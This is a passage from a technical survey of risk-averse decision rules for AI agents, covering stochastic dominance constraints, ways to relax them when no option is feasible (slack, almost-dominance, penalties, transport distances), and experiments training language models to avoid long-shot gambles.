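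Forethought points out another advantage of the utility function, which is that its choices do not change when we add the same independent risk to every option, just as they do not change with past rewards. This holds only if the average of $e^{-\alpha x}$ is finite. With the exponential background described above and $\alpha = 0.01$, this average is infinite, and the utility function cannot rank the options. The proposal is therefore better suited to an agent's own wealth than to the total value in the world.

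Forethought also argues that a system with this utility function would have little reason to abandon it, because the system's preferences satisfy the standard axioms of expected utility. The dominance-constrained rule violates one of these axioms, as the earlier example with options $A$ and $B$ showed.

Two experiments have tested whether language models can learn this kind of risk aversion. In *Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Risk Aversion in Language Models*, Zhang, Okoroafor and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B on low-stakes gambles and tested it on gambles with astronomically high stakes. Before training, the model chose the safe, cooperative option about 2% of the time.

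| Training method | Safe choices at astronomical stakes |
|---|---|
| Imitating worked answers | about 70% |
| Imitating worked answers, including some with tied options | about 70% |
| Direct preference optimization | 52% |
| Adjusting the model's internal activity | 39% |

The improvement is large, but even the best methods failed in about three out of ten cases. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the training is not yet a reliable safeguard.

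Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues (2026), in *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents*, instead wrote a first-person description of a risk-averse character. They gave one copy of each model this description in its prompt, then trained a second copy to respond like the first without it. The character was meant to be risk-averse but not timid: it should take $40 over a 50% chance of $100, but prefer a 75% chance of $600 to a guaranteed $5.

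They trained two Qwen and two Gemma models, with 9 to 31 billion parameters, and then tested them on four sets of questions in altered forms. The best versions of the two Qwen models chose correctly 90% and 95% of the time, compared with 46% to 57% for models trained directly on the original kind of question. For the Gemma models, direct training did as well or better.

One of the altered tests resembles the example in this section because the model had to divide a budget instead of picking from a list. Models trained directly on lists often put the whole budget into the gamble. They had apparently learned to pick the safer item from a list but not how much to stake. After character training, the larger Gemma model was instead too cautious on every question designed to test its degree of risk aversion. Character training hardly affected general knowledge, but it made all four models favour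 immediate rewards more.

These results are encouraging evidence about risk aversion in general, but weaker evidence about long shots. In one test question, the model has $70,000 and must choose between a 78% chance of gaining $890,000 and an 86% chance of gaining $28,000. With either option, it loses everything if the gamble fails. The target utility function favors the option with the smaller gain. A model could learn to answer such questions correctly and still respond badly to a one-in-a-million chance of a huge gain.

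Agents can also learn to aim for results that are good enough. In *Imitation Learning via Focused Satisficing*, Shah, Agadakos and colleagues (2025) trained agents to beat human demonstrations by a margin on several measures of performance, such as how far a simulated lunar lander touches down from its target. Once an agent beats a demonstration by the required margin on every measure, improving more brings no further reward, so the agent has no incentive to chase a huge prize. In our example, an agent with a target of 2 units would stake less than a billionth on the long shot, just enough to reach 2 if it won. Shah and colleagues tested how often their agents matched or beat the demonstrations, but not how they responded to long shots.

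No published experiment appears to have trained an agent under a dominance constraint and then offered it a long shot. A simple test based on the example would let the agent divide its budget and measure whether its stake falls from the whole budget to 1/11 of it to nothing as the benchmark rises from 0 to 1 to 1.1. Experimenters would have to give the agent the odds in advance or train it with more frequent prizes. Otherwise it might refuse the long shot only because it had never seen one win.

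## When no option satisfies the constraint

An agent with a sure benchmark may not risk falling below it for the sake of a huge prize, but it may not risk this for any other reason either. Suppose the benchmark $Y$ never falls below $a$. Its expected shortfall below $a$ is then zero, so second-order dominance requires

$$E[(a - X)_+] \le E[(a - Y)_+] = 0.$$

The shortfall of $X$ below $a$ is never negative, so its mean is zero only if $P(X < a) = 0$. First-order dominance implies second-order dominance, so it also requires $P(X < a) = 0$. Moving to a higher order doesn't remove this requirement, because the mean squared shortfall is also zero only if $P(X < a) = 0$.

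If every available action carries a one-in-a-billion chance of ending below a sure benchmark, no action satisfies the constraint. This is normal in the real world, where a truck can hit a delivery robot on the road and a fire can destroy one that stays in its garage. The solver then reports that the problem is infeasible, and someone has to decide what the agent does instead.

### How often this happens

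There is little systematic evidence on how often no option satisfies the constraint. Investors seem to face this problem rarely. In the studies of US industry portfolios described earlier, at least one portfolio dominated the market on past data in every window. But each window held at most a few hundred returns, so it almost certainly did not include a one-in-a-billion event.

The security-budget problem with two benchmarks usually had no solution when the tolerances were small. Dentcheva and Yi point out that a user may deliberately choose an ideal benchmark that cannot be reached, for example when planning radiation therapy. They also note that suitable benchmarks are especially hard to construct for multistage problems. Haskell and Jain assume that some policy satisfies their constraint.

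### Three options that fail for different reasons

Suppose the benchmark is 1 for certain and the agent has three alternatives.

| Option | Usual payoff | Bad payoff | Chance of the bad payoff | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rare catastrophe | 2 | −1,000,000 | 1 in a billion | 1.999 |
| Small risk | 2 | 0.9 | 1 in 100 | 1.989 |
| Better middle | 100 | 0 | 1 in 1,000 | 99.9 |

All three options violate the constraint. A designer who regards a loss of a million units as ruin would probably want the agent to refuse the first and accept the other two. But the expected shortfall below 1 is 0.001 for each option (plus a billionth for the first), so any relaxation that depends only on this number treats them alike.

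### A reference policy as the benchmark

If the benchmark is an existing policy, or inaction, that policy remains available, but the agent may then cause disasters as often as the benchmark does. Suppose the reference policy returns 1, except for a one-in-a-billion chance of −1,000,000. The option with the rare catastrophe now passes, because its catastrophe is no worse than the reference policy's own. The other two options also barely pass under SSD, because the reference policy's expected shortfall below 1 is slightly more than 0.001. A remote disaster in the benchmark can therefore let the agent accept common small losses.

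If the reference policy's bad payoff is instead 0 with the same probability, its expected shortfall is only a billionth, and none of the three options satisfies the constraint.

A reference policy can also block useful changes. Suppose the reference is the policy that sometimes loses a million, and a new policy pays 100 instead of 1 but has a two-in-a-billion chance of the same loss, twice the reference's chance. The new policy fails under both FSD and SSD. Refusing it seems absurd if the units are dollars, but many people would defend the refusal if the units are lives. If the new policy's possible loss were only 400,000, SSD would accept the doubled chance, but FSD would not.

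### Slack in the expected shortfall

Allowing a tolerance $\varepsilon$ in each expected shortfall, like the one used earlier for sampled constraints, also restores feasibility. A chance $p$ of ending $d$ units below a sure benchmark requires $\varepsilon = pd$, so the constraint again weights rare losses by chance times size. For example, a one-in-a-billion chance of losing one unit requires $\varepsilon = 10^{-9}$. With a tolerance of 0.002 all three options pass, and with 0.0005 all three fail.

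*Stochastic Dominance in Portfolio Analysis and Asset Pricing* (Lizyayev, 2010) proves two results that explain what this slack means. *Tractable Almost Stochastic Dominance* (Lizyayev and Ruszczynski, 2012) presents the same relaxation, which is called tractable because it still leads to linear programs.

By the first result, an option passes exactly when a nonnegative top-up with a mean of at most $\varepsilon$ would make it dominate the benchmark. Such a top-up can be constructed by raising every payoff below some floor to that floor, with the floor set so that the average top-up is $\varepsilon$. This eliminates the expected shortfall at every threshold up to the floor and lowers it by exactly $\varepsilon$ at every higher threshold. The slack is therefore like the fair premium for insurance that guarantees the floor. The premium for the rare catastrophe is just 0.001, but this is a reasonable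 measure of the harm only if an insurer could pay out a million units.

The second result is that no risk-averse person whose marginal utility never exceeds 1 loses more than $\varepsilon$ in expected utility when the option replaces the benchmark. If someone's marginal utility rises to 1,000 in a disaster, the loss can reach $1{,}000\varepsilon$. A small slack therefore gives little assurance to people whom a disaster would ruin.

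### Almost stochastic dominance

Leshno and Levy (2002), in *Preferred by "All" and Preferred by "Most" Decision Makers*, started from a choice between one dollar for certain and a gamble that pays a million dollars with probability 0.99 and nothing otherwise. Almost everyone would take the gamble, yet it does not dominate the dollar. Their remedy is to measure the violation relative to the total difference between the two distributions. $X$ almost dominates $Y$ in the first order if

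$$\int_{F_X > F_Y} \big(F_X(t) - F_Y(t)\big)\,dt \;\le\; \varepsilon \int \big|F_X(t) - F_Y(t)\big|\,dt, \qquad 0 < \varepsilon < 0.5.$$

In the example, the violation has an area of $0.01 \times 1 = 0.01$, and the area in the gamble's favour is about 990,000. The smallest $\varepsilon$ that works is therefore about 1 in 100 million. *Tests for almost stochastic dominance* (2024) calls this smallest $\varepsilon$ the minimum violation ratio.

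The rule is equivalent to requiring that everyone whose marginal utility varies by at most a factor of $1/\varepsilon - 1$ across outcomes weakly prefer $X$. With $\varepsilon = 0.01$, this factor is 99. As $\varepsilon$ approaches 0.5, it approaches 1, and the rule becomes a comparison of means.

The violation ratio is about 0.001 for both the rare catastrophe and the small risk, but only 0.00001 for the option with the better middle. The rule therefore favors large ordinary gains, as a designer might want, but it also favors tiny chances of vast gains. The long shot from the previous section, a one-in-a-million chance of a billion, has a violation ratio of just under 0.001 against a certain 1, so an agent with $\varepsilon = 0.001$ could stake everything on it. For any fixed $\varepsilon$, a large enough prize makes a long shot acceptable, so this relaxation removes the protection that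 the constraint was meant to give.

Lizyayev makes a similar objection with less extreme odds. A coin toss that loses a million dollars or wins a billion almost dominates a certain million at $\varepsilon \approx 0.002$, although most people would take the certain million. The slack in expected shortfall would have to be a million dollars to admit the coin toss.

A longer horizon can also affect the two relaxations in opposite ways. In another of Lizyayev's examples, a risky asset loses 20% with probability 0.4 and gains 25% with probability 0.6 in each period, while a safe asset always gains 3%.

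| Periods | Violation ratio | Slack needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.411 | 0.092 |
| 50 | 0.028 | 0.733 |

The expected shortfall grows over time, but the gains grow faster. With a fixed ratio of 0.1, an agent would refuse the risky asset for one period but could hold it for fifty. With a fixed slack of 0.1, the agent could hold the asset for one period but would refuse it for fifty.

A later correction to the second-order version of the rule compares areas between the expected-shortfall curves. *Portfolio Optimization Based on Almost Second-degree Stochastic Dominance* (Luo, Chen and Jaillet, 2024) gives an algorithm that finds the best portfolio under the corrected rule. On US industry data, its portfolios generally had higher average returns in later periods than those chosen with ordinary SSD, but were also riskier.

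The corrected rule depends on the range of outcomes over which the user measures the areas. Above the largest possible outcome, the gap between the two curves stays equal to the difference in means, so widening the range adds area in favour of the option with the higher mean. With a wide enough range, any option with a higher mean than the benchmark passes. *Generalized almost stochastic dominance* reports that the idea has not been widely adopted in practice, partly because it is difficult to implement.

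*Risk Aware Benchmarking of Large Language Models* (2023) avoids choosing $\varepsilon$ by ranking each model on its violation ratios against all the others. This helps compare models but cannot replace a constraint, because some model ranks first even if all of them are unsafe.

Violation ratios also depend on the scale of the outcomes, unlike first-order dominance. *Invariant measures of disagreement with stochastic dominance* (2018) argues that a measure of departures from dominance should ideally be independent of scale. Such a measure would suit quantities like RAD's harm scores.

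### Penalties and distances

If a penalty with weight $\alpha$ replaces the constraint, the problem always has a solution. When the agent compares a single option with the benchmark, the penalty turns out to be Leshno and Levy's rule in another form. Let $V$ be the area of the first-order violation and $A$ the total area between the distribution functions. Junová, Kopa and Vitali (2024), in *Relaxing stochastic dominance constraints in portfolio optimization*, use the fact that the option's mean exceeds the benchmark's by $A - 2V$. The option therefore scores at least as well as the benchmark when

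$$A - 2V \ge \alpha V, \qquad \text{that is,} \qquad \frac{V}{A} \le \frac{1}{\alpha + 2}.$$

A weight of 998 corresponds to $\varepsilon = 0.001$, and a large enough prize again outweighs any violation.

When no option satisfies the constraint, raising $\alpha$ causes the opposite problem. Suppose a fourth option pays 1, except for a 1-in-2,000 chance of 0. Its expected shortfall below 1 is half that of the option with the better middle. If $\alpha$ exceeds about 198,000, an agent choosing between these two takes the fourth option and gives up 99 units in almost every case to reduce the expected shortfall by 0.0005.

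The result also depends on how the penalty or limit measures the violation. Junová and Kopa (2025), in *Measures of stochastic non-dominance in portfolio optimization*, measure the transport distance to the closest outcome that dominates the benchmark. Under SSD, as noted earlier, the ordinary distance is just the slack needed. A distance of order 2 squares each move before averaging and then takes the square root. Against a sure benchmark of 1, it is

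$$\sqrt{E\big[(1 - X)_+^2\big]}.$$

This is 31.6 for the rare catastrophe, 0.01 for the small risk and 0.032 for the better middle. A limit of 0.05 therefore gives the result the designer wanted. The agent could still accept a chance of losing a million units, but only if that chance were below about 2.5 in $10^{15}$.

Junová and colleagues tested limits on both distances with 49 US industry portfolios and a market index over the 96 calendar years from 1928 to 2023.

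| Limit on the distance | Order | Gain in mean annual return over strict SSD | Periods with everything in one industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (strict SSD) | either | none | 6% |
| 0.001 | 1 | 2.37 points | 29% |
| 0.001 | 2 | 1.28 points | 15% |

Relaxing the constraint led the optimizer to concentrate the portfolio, but less so under the order-2 distance. Even portfolios that met the strict constraint on past data met it on later data in only 10% of the years. These portfolios contained no one-in-a-billion disasters, so the test compares the two distances only on ordinary market risk.

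### Enforcing only part of the constraint

The user can also drop the lowest thresholds. With a sure benchmark of 1, enforcing only thresholds from $1 + \delta$ upward has almost the same effect as a slack of $\delta$, because the benchmark's shortfall at the first enforced threshold is $\delta$. All three options pass once $\delta$ is slightly above 0.001.

Dropping the lowest CVaR levels can let the agent risk losing a million units but not a tenth of a unit. If the constraint covers only levels from 0.005 upward, the rare catastrophe passes because the worst 0.5% of its outcomes still average about 1.8. The small risk fails because the worst 0.5% of its outcomes are all 0.9.

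A third possibility is to keep every threshold and lower the whole benchmark. Lowering it by 0.1 allows the small risk but still excludes any chance of a larger loss.

| What the designer relaxes | Rare catastrophe | Small risk | Better middle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of falling below each threshold | $10^{-9}$ | 0.01 | 0.001 |
| Expected shortfall | 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.001 |
| Distance of order 2 | 31.6 | 0.01 | 0.032 |
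| Level of the benchmark | 1,000,001 | 0.1 | 1 |
| Violation ratio | 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.00001 |
| Lowest CVaR level enforced | 0.001 | 0.011 | 0.001 |

(Each entry is the smallest relaxation that admits the option.)

The first row relaxes first-order dominance by allowing a little extra probability below each threshold. It admits the catastrophe most easily, and would do so however large the loss. If the benchmark is lowered instead, whether the catastrophe is admitted depends only on the size of the loss, not its probability. The other rows combine probability and size in different ways. The choice of relaxation therefore determines which risks the agent will take, even if the designer only wanted the solver to return an answer.

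The designer can make this choice openly by writing the acceptable risks into the benchmark. Suppose the benchmark pays 0 with probability 1 in 1,000 and 1 otherwise. Under SSD, the small risk and the better middle now satisfy the constraint, and the rare catastrophe fails. But the constraint still rules out any action that could pay less than 0, so the problem remains infeasible if every action carries that risk.

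To avoid this, the designer has to extend the benchmark's tail down to the worst outcome any action could cause and assign a probability to each level of loss. For example, a benchmark with a one-in-a-trillion chance of −1,000,000 would admit actions with that chance of disaster and still exclude the one-in-a-billion catastrophe. Such probabilities are hard to justify, and no realistic number of samples could show that an action stays within them.
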